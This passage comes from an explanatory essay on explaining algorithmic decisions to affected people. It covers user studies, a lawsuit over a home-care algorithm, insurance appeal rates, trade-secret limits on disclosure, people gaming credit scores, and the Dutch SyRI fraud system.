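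People who discussed the employment system asked which factors it used. They also asked questions that a list of factors does not answer, such as why the agency wanted the system, whether counsellors would still get to know job-seekers through conversation, and how anyone could correct a mistake. One job-seeker also asked whether there was a right of appeal.

Follow-up questions mattered too. One counsellor asked what the factor "regional labour market" meant, learned that it also stood in for where a person lived, and called this "quite discriminatory". Someone who saw only the factor's name in a letter would probably have missed the problem.

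After the explanations, four people rated their understanding higher than before and six rated it lower. One of the six said that talking about the system had made them realise they did not understand it. Others wanted to know how the interviewer would vote, and some said they probably wouldn't care about the system even if someone used it on them. The study was small, and participants were voting on a system in general, so they may have cared less than a person whose own application has just failed.

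An experiment by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) suggests that explanations can also hide unfairness. Participants read short biographies alongside an AI system's guess at each person's occupation, with the words that influenced the guess highlighted. When the highlighted words were about gender, participants overruled more of the guesses that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, participants tended to accept the guesses, even wrong ones that followed a stereotype. The explanations did not help them tell right guesses from wrong ones. These participants were judging decisions about other people, but a borrower could be similarly misled if a lender's reasons look legitimate.

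Expert help can make a large difference. A state program in Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and it cut some people's hours sharply. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* (2018) that legal aid lawyers sued and the case exposed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy. Few of the people who lost care could have found those errors from a letter about the decision. Schmude and colleagues recommend that researchers work with organisations that already give people legal or financial help, so that those organisations can explain AI decisions too.

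Most people don't contest decisions even when they receive reasons. US health insurers generally have to explain why they refuse to pay for treatment. KFF found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, although insurers reversed about 44% of the denials they appealed. These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved, and people are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Even so, clearer explanations may not lead to many more appeals if people are held back by obstacles such as illness, lack of time or not knowing that they can appeal.

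### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that explanations give away valuable secrets. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument against CK, and Austrian law supported it by generally denying access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

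This is a reasonable compromise because one counterfactual reveals little about a formula. A competitor that collected many counterfactuals could work out much more. In the hospital score, for example, four well-chosen cases would show that any two signs lead to a referral and one does not. But a person can ask only about her own case, so a competitor would need the help of many customers. The bigger drawback is that the person may have to trust an official's word that the explanation is true.

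The other common objection is that people will game the system once they know what counts. This depends on what they would have to do. If a lender rewards people for paying off debts, a borrower who pays hers off raises her score and also becomes a safer customer. If it rewards long credit histories, she can pay a stranger to add her to an old credit card account, as some Americans do, which may raise her score without making her more likely to repay. Lenders have more reason to hide factors like this, but also more reason to stop using them.

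The objection is strongest for fraud detection, and Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. But secrecy can also protect a bad system. The Dutch government would not reveal how SyRI, a system that looked for welfare fraud, assessed risk, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using SyRI because nobody outside the government could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. A government could keep the signs of fraud it looks for secret from the public and let an independent inspector examine them. It would still need to tell a person under suspicion which of her records had led the system to flag her, because she may be the only one who knows that a record is wrong.
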